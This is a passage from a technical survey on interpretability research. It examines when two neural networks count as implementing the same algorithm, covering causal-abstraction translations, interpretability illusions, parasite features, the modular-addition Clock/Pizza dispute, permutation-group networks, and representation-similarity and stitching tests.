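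The proof does not extend to earlier layers, because the scores are a linear function of the final hidden vector only. The nonlinear steps between the earlier layers and the scores can undo a nonlinear difference between two networks. Suppose an early unit in one network holds n, for n = 1, 2 and 3, while the matching unit in another holds n², which is 1, 4 and 9. No affine map turns the first list into the second, because an affine map would keep the equal steps equal. But a few ReLU units can turn 1, 4 and 9 back into 1, 2 and 3, and the two networks can be identical after that. Lee and Kondor say that the middle layers may have "weaker, richer, or only approximate symmetry classes". To extend the theorem, someone would have to show how the later computation constrains the earlier activations.

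The theorem applies to any two networks with equal scores that meet its conditions, even if they use different methods. For example, one might add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time while the other uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. So a linear match between two final layers is not evidence that the networks reached their answers in the same way, though the theorem is still a good reason to treat affine changes in the final layer as changes of coordinates.

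### Variables that linear maps miss

Some networks use variables that no linear map can isolate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to memorize a sequence of tokens and repeat it. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates the same set of activations at each step. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, learned what the researchers call onion representations, in which each token has a direction and its position in the sequence determines the size of its contribution along that direction. The researchers had first expected the networks to keep the token at each position in its own linear subspace.

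An example with made-up sizes shows why this is nonlinear. Suppose the only tokens are "a" and "b", and a token contributes 1 in the first position, 0.1 in the second and 0.01 in the third. To find out whether the second token is "a", we have to read the first decimal digit of the total along the direction for "a":

| Sequence | Total for "a" | Is the second token "a"? |
|---|---|---|
| b b a | 0.01 | No |
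| b a a | 0.11 | Yes |
| a b a | 1.01 | No |
| a a a | 1.11 | Yes |

The answer alternates as the total rises, so no single cutoff works. The direction for "b" doesn't help, because its total is always 1.11 minus the total for "a". The second token becomes easy to read only after one removes the first token's contribution.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that networks can use only linearly encoded variables, but it comes from small networks. Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 units learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although Csordás and colleagues found that these networks were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. They cite Li and colleagues' finding that a GPT model trained on Othello games represents the board nonlinearly, along with later work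 on game playing that assumes linear variables.

### Simple nonlinear maps

An obvious compromise is to allow nonlinear translations as long as they are simple. This would let researchers find an onion representation without allowing the enormous lookup tables that make every algorithm fit. But it is hard to define "simple" and to decide how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same problem with probes, small models trained to read some property off a network's activations. A complex enough probe can learn to compute the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as testing how much a probe can memorize or measuring the trade-off between its accuracy and its complexity, but never settled the question.

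Lee and Kondor suggest that applying an affine map to the activations shouldn't make a property easier or harder for a probe to read, so the set of allowed probes should be unaffected by such maps. Among sets of continuous probes built by scaling and adding a finite number of basic ones, the only sets that meet this requirement, apart from a trivial case, consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes with a constant term, and degree 2 also allows products of two coordinates.

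The number of terms in a polynomial is a worse measure of simplicity than its degree. Lee and Kondor fitted a probe with 50 terms, changed the coordinates, and required the probe to keep using the same kinds of terms. Its R² fell to −18.3, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The full degree-2 polynomial carried over to the new coordinates with almost no error.

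This principle doesn't determine which degree to choose. Unlike a probe, a translation must also be invertible, so that researchers can change a variable and convert the result back into activations.

Limits on complexity raise a further problem, which is an inference from the definition of an equivalence relation and not a result from the papers discussed here. Suppose two networks count as the same algorithm when an allowed translation turns one into the other. This relation is guaranteed to be symmetric if undoing an allowed translation is also allowed, and transitive if carrying out two in a row is allowed. Some classes pass this test and others don't:

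| Class of translations | Two in a row | Undoing one |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations | Turns of 20 and 30 degrees make a turn of 50 | Turn back |
| Invertible linear maps | The product of two invertible matrices is invertible | Use the inverse matrix |
| Invertible affine maps | 2x + 1, then tripling, gives 6x + 3 | Subtract 1, then halve |
| Invertible polynomials of degree 3 or less | Cubing twice gives x⁹, which has degree 9 | The cube root is not a polynomial |
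| Reversible networks with at most ten layers | May need up to 20 layers | Run the layers backward |

Suppose cubing a variable turns network P into Q, and cubing it again turns Q into R. If we allow polynomial transformations only up to degree 3, P counts as the same algorithm as Q, and Q as the same as R, but P might not count as the same as R, because cubing twice gives degree 9. Some limits avoid this problem, such as degree 1, which allows exactly the affine maps.

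Allowing any number of steps that each respect the limit would restore transitivity, but it would make the limit ineffective, because a long enough series of ten-layer networks can be arbitrarily complicated. Researchers can also avoid the problem by checking whether the networks implement the same algorithms from an agreed list, rather than comparing the networks directly. The results would then depend on coordinates, because an algorithm that can be found in one network with a ten-layer translation may need twenty layers in a recoded version of the same network.

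The test can rule out a class of transformations as a direct standard of sameness, but passing it is not enough. The class of all invertible maps passes, even though it makes practically every algorithm fit.

### Dormant pathways

Even linear maps and rotations can find variables that a network doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raised this problem for methods that replace part of a layer's activations along chosen directions, such as distributed alignment search (DAS). Such a replacement can change the output exactly as changing a variable would, but through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs.

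Suppose a network with three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, returns its input x. The first unit holds x, but nothing uses it. The second is always 0 and has an outgoing weight of 2. The third holds x and has an outgoing weight of 1. The output is therefore 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x on every ordinary run.

We now run the network on 5 and insert a value from a run on 9. We rotate the first two units by 45 degrees, which gives the new coordinates (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2. We replace the first of these with its value from the run on 9 and rotate back. The first unit now holds 7 and the second holds 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 5 = 9. The new coordinate looks as if it holds x only because the replacement activated the second unit, which is otherwise always 0. The third unit, which produces the answer on ordinary runs, still holds 5.

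Makelov and colleagues call such cases interpretability illusions. They don't conclude that the method is useless, and they discuss what further evidence would show that the chosen directions are correct.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. A search for illusions can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

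Part of the dispute is about directions that don't affect the rest of the network. Suppose a layer stores the same number in two units, and later layers read only one of them. The natural direction for the number involves both units. Changing the number along that direction also changes the unread unit, but an intervention isn't suspect merely because part of it has no effect. In the three-unit network, however, the part that does have an effect never carries the information on ordinary runs.

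### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a wider class of spurious variables, which they call parasite features. Their definition uses two kinds of direction in a layer's activations. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't. A steering direction is one along which moving the activations far enough either way determines the output. A translation finds a parasite feature if it links a discriminative direction to a steering direction when the two are causally independent in the network, so that information from the first changes the output through the second.

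In their thought experiment, a language model has an inert unit that registers the gender of a sentence's subject. The unit's activation, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Another activation, k, lies along the direction that controls the verb. The model uses "is" when k is negative and "are" when k is positive. If every subject is singular, we can set k = −1 in every sentence.

We can define new variables u = g and v = k − g. This change of variables is linear and invertible, since g = u and k = u + v. In a sentence about a man, u is −1 and v is 0. In a sentence about a woman, u is 1 and v is −2. If we insert the woman's u into the man's sentence, k becomes 1 + 0 = 1, and the model writes "are". If we insert the man's u into the woman's sentence, k becomes −1 − 2 = −3, and the model writes "is". We would expect these effects if gender controlled the verb, but the model never uses the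 gender unit.

A rotation can produce the same illusion, but only if the gender signal is strong. If we rotate g and k by 45 degrees and replace the man's value of (g + k)/√2 with the woman's, k becomes 0, exactly on the boundary between "is" and "are". If the gender unit used −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, the same swap would give k = 2 and produce "are". A rotation can't amplify a weak signal as a general linear map can, so Sutter, Yao and colleagues need stricter conditions to prove that rotations can find parasites.

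They looked for a real version of the gender example in the language model Pythia-1b. They trained translations on 400 pairs of sentences to make masculine subjects produce singular verbs and feminine subjects produce plural verbs. They then tested the translations on 50 new pairs. They compared rotations with the slightly larger class of translations that had been used to find a carry variable in Llama3.1-8B. The larger class had the stronger effect in Pythia-1b.

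In another model, Qwen2-1.5b, the larger class multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17 in its best layer, compared with about 8 for rotations. In GPT2-medium the factors for the two classes were roughly 12 and 13. The researchers don't know whether the rotations found parasites there or the result has another explanation. Either way, restricting the class to rotations didn't prevent researchers from steering verbs by gender.

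These models write "is" after a singular subject whether it is a man or a woman, so their ordinary answers already refute the proposed algorithm, in which they choose verbs by gender. The carry variable in Llama3.1-8B is more worrying because the model's ordinary answers do not refute it. The model adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and carrying a 1 is a reasonable guess about how it does so. The only sign of a problem so far was that removing the variable hardly affected the model's accuracy.

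Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained a separate translation for each whole number from 1 to 9, to make the same carry information change the answer by that number instead of 10. Every one succeeded on at least 96.6% of the tests. Nobody adds by letting a carry change the sum by 7, yet the translation for 7 worked. A translation for 10 would therefore probably work whether or not the model ever carries, so its success is weak evidence that the model does.

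The researchers also mapped how the output changed as they moved the activations through the two learned dimensions. For the gender and carry variables, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. They did the same for a genuine variable, whether the subject is singular or plural. Each input already lay in the region that produced its own verb form, so the same direction could both separate the inputs and control the output.

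Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe Makelov's illusions as a special case of parasite features. A parasite requires neither a direction that the rest of the network ignores nor a dormant one. The model may use the steering direction all the time for other inputs, so checking for unusual activations may not reveal a parasite.

The weak point of the definition is the phrase "causally independent". Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that causal independence is hard to define in a deep network, and offer two conditions that they think are usually sufficient. One is that the properties are unrelated in the training data, like gender and verb number. The other is that moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other controls the output. The first condition is of little use for carrying, because the rules of arithmetic relate the carry to the tens digit of a sum. Calling the carry variable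 a parasite requires evidence about how the model adds, which was the original question. The removal test and the nine other amounts provide some of that evidence, but the model could still have a carry variable in nonlinear form.

### Translations that work on new inputs

Another proposal restricts a translation's performance rather than its form. A translation would count only if it still works on inputs that researchers didn't use to find it. Geiger and colleagues give three reasons to care about this: researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, they often want to know how it will behave after further training, and most tasks are open-ended, so no list of examples covers them.

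They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which linear translations passed a test of this kind. Locating a network's variables helped to predict how it would behave on variants of a task where other prediction methods could fail. If the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, for instance, it shouldn't matter whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The requirement also ruled out some bad translations of the Pythia models. Translations that had matched an algorithm to a model with random weights failed when the names were new.

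But parasites can pass this test too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues asked Llama3.1-8B whether sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" were positive or negative. The adjectives should determine the answer, but the researchers trained a translation to make the subject's topic determine it, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. They tested the translation on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. Swapping the topic variable between a sentence about food and one about entertainment multiplied the odds of the intended label over the other by about 37. Swaps between two sentences on the same topic also raised the odds of that topic's label, because the researchers had trained the translation to do this too.

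The translation's success on new words is unsurprising, because the model represents "concert" and "festival" much like the entertainment words in the training set, and the same direction controls its sentiment prediction for all these sentences. If the word representations and the sentiment direction are both stable, a false link between them is stable too. Testing on new inputs can expose a translation that has memorized its examples, but not one that consistently exploits an unrelated feature of the network.

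The result also depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. A translation may work for new names but fail for new sentence structures, and the requirement doesn't specify how far the translation must generalize.

### Natural operations on representations

One could also require every intervention to change something that the network uses as a representation. Geiger and colleagues adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. The inert gender unit carries information about gender, but the model doesn't use that information. The carry variable in Llama3.1-8B also seems to fail the second condition, even though it passed the intervention test.

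Geiger and colleagues connect this requirement with prediction. A child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces can apply the same method to arrows only if the child's own way of processing arrows puts "same direction" in the place that "same expression" had for faces. An algorithm is more likely to predict a system's behavior in new cases if the system itself works with the algorithm's variables, because otherwise nothing ensures that a new input will give those variables the right values. This is also a reason to prefer linear maps when later layers read information linearly, and to allow curved representations in networks that naturally produce them.

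The drawback is that "natural" and "use" are hard to test. One method is to remove a variable and see whether performance drops, but a network may compensate for the loss. The requirement is also stricter than the view that causal control is enough for implementation. Geiger and colleagues keep that broader view in their definition and use naturalness to decide which implementations explain something.

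They expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between kinds of task. That is reasonable for explaining one system at a time, but researchers who claim that a child and a network compare pairs by the same algorithm need one standard for both. If they allow only linear maps for the network and more flexible ones for the child, the child may match the algorithm only because the child's test was easier to pass.

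## Disputed sameness in networks trained on clock arithmetic

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether small networks trained on modular addition use one algorithm or several. Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. With a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 gives 2. Researchers can run these networks on every possible input and read every weight, so a lack of data doesn't explain the disagreement.

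### Adding angles or averaging points

The best-known method is the Clock, the dial-turning method that Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in language models. With a modulus of 12, the number t sits on a circle at an angle of 30t degrees, so 3 + 5 becomes 90 + 150 = 240 degrees, the position of 8. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative called the Pizza, which uses the same circle but averages the two points. The midpoint between 3 and 5 lies at 120 degrees and, on a circle of radius 1, is 0.87 from the center. Doubling its angle gives 240 degrees, again the position of 8.

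| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: midpoint's angle | Midpoint's distance from center | Doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 240 | 120 | 1 | 240 |
| 3 + 5 | 240 | 120 | 0.87 | 240 |
| 0 + 8 | 240 | 300 | 0.5 | 600, or 240 after a full turn |
| 1 + 7 | 240 | None | 0 | None |
| 0 + 6 | 180 | None | 0 | None |

The last two rows show the Pizza's weakness. When two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the center, which has no angle. The midpoint alone isn't enough to tell 1 + 7 from 0 + 6, although the answers differ.

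The Clock and the Pizza also need different operations. A network stores each point as the cosine and sine of its angle. The Clock adds two angles, and since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, it has to multiply, which attention layers can do. The Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). To double an angle t, a network can use |cos t| − |sin t|, which is close to cos 2t.

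Networks handle opposite pairs by using several circles. On a circle with frequency k, each number's angle is k times its angle on the circle with frequency 1. With a modulus of 59, numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite when k = 3 (183 degrees apart) but only 43 degrees apart when k = 17.

A modulus of 12 is harder. If k is odd, 0 and 6 are still opposite each other, and if k is even, they share a position, so the answers 0 and 6 can't be told apart. Zhong and colleagues found a helper circle that solves this. Consecutive numbers are 60 degrees apart on the helper circle. The network takes the midpoint of the two inputs there, and the answer is in the opposite direction on the original circle. For 0 + 6, the midpoint is at 0 degrees, and the opposite direction is 180 degrees, which is 6. For 1 + 7, the midpoint is at 60 degrees, and the opposite direction is 240 degrees, which is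 8.

### Tests that separate the two methods

Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers with a modulus of 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, which combines the two inputs in the same way whatever they are and so can't multiply them. Their tests gave very different results for the two networks:

| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
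| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the first number's position affects an answer's score in the same way as a small change to the second's. The effects are the same if the network averages the two positions, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other.

Distance irrelevance comes from the formulas for the scores. Write w for the angle between consecutive numbers. On one circle, the two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

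- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the center, so the score of the right answer depends on how far apart a and b are. A distance irrelevance near 0 means that little besides this difference affects the score. When the team isolated each main circle of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A single circle gave only 32.8% accuracy, and the errors occurred at particular differences between a and b, as expected for the Pizza.

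The team then trained many networks with attention set between constant and ordinary. They found a fairly sharp boundary between Pizza-like and Clock-like networks, with some possible hybrids. The two methods don't cover every network. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task placed the numbers on circles. Others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left those methods for later study.

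Zhong and colleagues also prove that the distance factor appears whenever a network treats a and b alike and only adds up their coordinates. They therefore define the Pizza by its pattern of scores, so the term covers different circuits that produce that pattern. Their claim that there are two algorithms is about two patterns of scores.

### A shared strategy

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention all follow one strategy. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a sum to be broken into smaller ones. To add 3 and 5 modulo 12, one can first work modulo 3, where the remainders 0 and 2 add to 2, and then modulo 4, where the remainders 3 and 1 add to 0. The first result limits the answer to 2, 5, 8 or 11,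 and the second to 0, 4 or 8, so the answer is 8. Mathematicians call these evenly spaced sets cosets.

This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. But on the circle with k = 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbors, because 7 × 17 = 119, one more than twice 59. A unit that is most active for 0 is therefore nearly as active for 7 and 52, and a little less for 14 and 45. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives some candidate answers higher scores than others, and the right answer is the one that scores high at every frequency. They prove that for modulus n, a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the rest.

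The tests covered networks with one to four layers. In networks without attention, replacing each unit's activity with simple waves in a and b preserved 100% accuracy. The simple description fitted the first layer of transformers well, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, all the architectures learned frequencies that matched those cosets more often than other frequencies.

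To compare units with different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues renumber the inputs. If we list the numbers as 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, a unit with k = 17 goes through one slow wave, like a unit with k = 1. Multiplying everything by 7 also preserves addition, since 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 21 + 35 = 56. This renumbering changes the inputs, unlike the translations used in causal abstraction.

McCracken and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with the claim that Clock and Pizza circuits differ. They say that very different circuits can carry out the shared strategy, just as programmers can implement breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of links, with different data structures. So far, the dispute is about the criterion for sameness, since earlier researchers used "algorithm" for the computation on one circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network.

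They place the strategy at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves. Marr's separate algorithmic level describes how the system solves it. Still, attributing the strategy to a network claims more than that it adds correctly, because a table of stored sums would give the same answers without combining frequencies. So would Llama-3.1-8B's base-10 method for questions about months, which, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, reaches an ordinary sum such as 14 before converting it to 2. The Clock and the Pizza have no such intermediate result.

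### Does the Clock occur at all?

A later paper by much of the same team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes a factual challenge by re-examining the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. The team grouped the units in the first layer after attention by frequency and analysed each group together. If attention had already added the angles, each group's points should lie on a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. The supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the Pizza.

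Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Their theorem gives little independent support for this, because it assumes that each unit receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, which rules out the Clock's products. The measurements are much better evidence. The original account of the Clock requires ordinary attention to do all the multiplying, and the measurements make that unlikely.

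The evidence that the two kinds of transformer are the same is weaker. The researchers trained hundreds of networks and found that some units in those with ordinary attention carry a wave in a + b, so attention seems to do a little multiplying. They also repeated the earlier tests, using a statistical distance that is about 0 when two groups of networks have the same results. On gradient symmetricity, the networks with constant and ordinary attention were 0.78 apart, while the most different pair of architectures were 1.35 apart. On distance irrelevance, the constant and ordinary attention networks were only 0.21 apart. The two groups overlap, so neither test always identifies a network's type, but the paper's statement that they are very close "under all metrics" is too strong.

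The same paper extends the shared account to a network that receives the two numbers separately instead of adding their positions. Its first layer keeps both points, which gives four coordinates. Each point can move around its own circle, so the possible pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the matching coordinates of the two points turns the torus into the Pizza's disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a simpler version of the torus. But this projection has no inverse. With a modulus of 12, for example, 0 + 6 and 1 + 7 are different points on the torus that both map to the center of the disc. The relation is like abstraction, which can hold in only one direction.

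The verdicts on modular addition therefore use different standards:

| Verdict | What has to match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues: several algorithms | How the scores depend on the two inputs | The circuit that produces the pattern |
| McCracken and colleagues: one algorithm | The strategy of combining several frequencies | The frequencies, and how the units for each one combine a and b |
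| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues: one algorithm | The shapes that the activations form, and the map from torus to circle that they build up | The intermediate shape, if it is a linear projection of the torus |

Even if some network did run the Clock, whether it counted as the same algorithm as the Pizza would depend on which transformations we allow. No invertible map turns the Pizza's midpoints into the Clock's points, because 3 + 5 and 0 + 8 have different midpoints but the same total angle. But causal abstraction also allows maps that merge different values. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, so the midpoint is never at the center and doubling its angle always gives the Clock's point. An algorithm with a single inner variable for the total angle can then describe both methods.

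This requires a nonlinear rule for reading the variable, since no linear map doubles angles. Someone who allows only linear maps will find the total angle in the Clock right after attention, but in the Pizza only after the ReLU units have doubled the midpoint's angle. The choice also depends on purpose. Anyone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to know about the midpoints.

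Researchers have not settled on what counts as the same algorithm in these networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, cites the Clock and the Pizza as proof that several algorithms exist for modular addition, but also credits later work with unifying all the known ones.

### Networks that combine permutations

A similar dispute concerns permutations, or shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and these shuffles form a group called S₅. A network receives two shuffles and has to find the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Modular addition is the same kind of task, with rotations of a clock face instead of shuffles.

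In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) propose an algorithm based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. On the clock face, 3 and 5 become rotations by 90 and 150 degrees, whose product is a rotation by 240 degrees. The algorithm looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c and adds up the diagonal entries. For a rotation by θ this sum is 2 cos θ, so for 3 + 5 the candidate 8 scores 2 and 7 scores 1.73. The Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

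Every representation breaks into irreducible ones, which can't be split further. In the main S₅ network, two of these explained 84.8% of the variation in scores. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the product matrices for the larger one raised the network's error from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the error of about 4.8 from guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. In their account, units track where cards go. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place k, and the second moves the card in place m to place 5. Together they move the card from place 1 to place 5 exactly when k = m. A unit can check this by subtracting a number that depends on m from a number that depends on k, so that the two cancel when k = m.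 ReLU turns negative differences into zero, so a second unit subtracts in the opposite order. There are 25 pairs of starting and ending places, and the results for all of them determine the combined shuffle.

The shuffles that move a card from one given position to another form a coset, and Stander and colleagues found units that responded to several kinds of coset. In 126 of 128 networks, removing every unit that didn't fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one unit detect differences in both directions. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the error fell, an improvement that the representation account doesn't predict.

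Part of this dispute is factual. Chughtai and colleagues reported finding tables of matrices in the input weights and matrix multiplication in the hidden layer. Stander and colleagues found neither, except for the simplest representation, which assigns 1 or −1 to each shuffle. They considered the rest of the evidence compatible with both accounts.

For the most common representation, much of the remaining disagreement is about the criterion for sameness. The 25 answers about card movements form a grid of 0s and 1s. This grid is a matrix for the shuffle, and removing a constant part leaves the larger of the two representations that Chughtai and colleagues found. Linear maps convert each form into the other. So if we allow linear recoding, a layer that holds all 25 answers also holds the product matrix, even if no unit multiplied anything. The factual question is then how the network computes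 the answers, and Stander and colleagues' interventions favor subtraction.

They argue that the two accounts can't be equivalent in general, because cosets and irreducible representations don't match one to one. S₅ has 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets, but far fewer irreducible representations. Circuits for the same subgroup used different representations in different networks, so they count as the same circuit under the coset account but not under the representation account.

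Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combine the two accounts. They found that the networks learn a small set of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange. For the main representation of S₅, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each shuffle permutes them in the same way as it permutes the cards. Each unit subtracts a number for one shuffle from a number for the other, as in the coset account, but both numbers come from a representation.

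They judged an explanation by whether it helps to prove that a network is accurate without running it on every input. This is a demanding test, because an explanation that leaves out an important step can't be used to complete the proof. Their own explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their S₅ networks. They couldn't prove any useful guarantee using only the earlier explanations. The result doesn't establish what the other 55% of the networks do.

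McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will describe networks trained on any group. They tested this only on modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for permutations, so the conjecture remains untested on other groups.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the group S₅ from different random starting points and found that they differed in which representations they used and how many. They still say that all the networks run one algorithm, because each follows the same recipe. A standard that required a linear translation between hidden layers would count networks with different representations as running different algorithms, since no linear map turns the matrix entries of one irreducible representation into those of another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists predicting which representations a network will learn as an open problem.

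He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that in a simplified model of training, each unit almost always settles on a single irreducible representation, for any finite group. This explains why researchers keep finding representations in these networks, but it doesn't show whether ReLU networks multiply or subtract, because the units in the proof square their total input instead of applying ReLU. Squaring x + y produces the term 2xy, so these units multiply by design.

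## Measuring whether two networks share an algorithm

Comparing the networks for clock arithmetic required first working out each network's method by hand, which is slow even for small networks. Several tests compare two networks without a description of how either one works. Each test ignores some differences between networks and counts others, so it defines a class of allowed transformations, whether or not anyone states it.

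### Comparing activations

A common test runs both networks on the same inputs. For each network, it measures how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of inputs. The measure is often a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The two networks get a high score if the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that such scores can be only loosely related to the function a network computes. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, where a matrix W₁ turns the input x into activations W₁x and a matrix W₂ turns those into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the basis of the activations but leaves the output the same. Suppose two inputs have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose dot product is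 0. If Q adds the second entry to the first, the activations become (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose dot product is 1. Braun and colleagues also chose weights that arrange the activations for the items in a small task in the shape of an elephant, without changing the network's answers. Conversely, changing only W₂ gives a network with the same activations and a different function.

Training can remove some of this freedom. The solutions to a task with the smallest total squared weights all share one pattern of similarities, which the training data determine. Braun and colleagues found that networks also need task-specific activations to tolerate noise in their weights, but not to tolerate noise in their inputs or do well on new examples. Two trained networks may therefore have similar activations because both tolerate noise in their weights.

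Dot products stay the same under rotations but not under other linear maps, so this test counts Q as a real difference. A test that fits the best linear map between the two networks' activations would ignore Q.

### Stitching networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a new layer that applies an affine map, and train only that new layer. If the combined network is about as accurate as the second network was by itself, the two networks count as similar where they were joined. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak argued in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) that networks with very different internal representations would fail this test.

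Later experiments contradict that. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used a new layer to connect late layers of one image classifier to much earlier layers of another, and still got high accuracy. They suggested that the new layer doesn't reproduce the activations the second classifier normally receives, but produces different ones that lead to similar results.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested front networks that carried no relevant information. They trained one network to classify plain patches of color and another to read gray handwritten digits, then stitched the color network into the digit network. The combination classified the color patches with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. They also replaced the front network with ten random vectors, one for each class, plus noise.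 When they stitched these noisy vectors into a network trained on ImageNet photographs, accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest stitching points but between 97% and 100% at the four later ones. The ImageNet network's own accuracy was 76%.

Smith and colleagues think stitching works in these cases mainly because the activations form well-separated clusters. An affine map can send any three points in a plane to any other three, as long as the original points don't lie on one line. With enough dimensions, it can do the same for ten cluster centers. In another experiment, they used a stitching layer to join a digit network to itself, and the layer learned to make the network label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a suitable map.

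*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training the stitching layer to reproduce the end network's usual activations instead of the right answers, as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing behavior. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) links the two kinds of test mathematically by showing that a measure of similarity between activations can bound the error of a stitched network.

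The other repair checks which inputs each network treats alike. A color classifier may have the same activations for a red 3 and a red 7, while a digit classifier must distinguish them. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, start from random noise and adjust it until the front network's activations nearly match those for a real image. They train the new layer to reproduce the end network's response to this artificial image, then test it on real ones. If the end network responds differently to the two images, the stitched network will disagree with it on the real one. By this test, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier studies suggested.

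This is a better test of whether two networks use the same information, but they can use it in different ways. Program A, which adds the numbers from 1 to n in order, and program C, which computes n(n + 1)/2, both need only n.

### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva compare families of networks instead of single pairs. Under their principle, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make this precise by fixing an architecture and a class of allowed alignments between its variables and those of an interpretation. An interpretation's implementations are all the settings of the network's mechanisms that match it under some allowed alignment. The distance d between two implementations measures how much their activations differ on the task's inputs.

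Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of implementations of two interpretations. Their distance is the Hausdorff distance:

d_H(S₁, S₂) = max( sup_{a ∈ S₁} inf_{b ∈ S₂} d(a, b), sup_{b ∈ S₂} inf_{a ∈ S₁} d(a, b) ).

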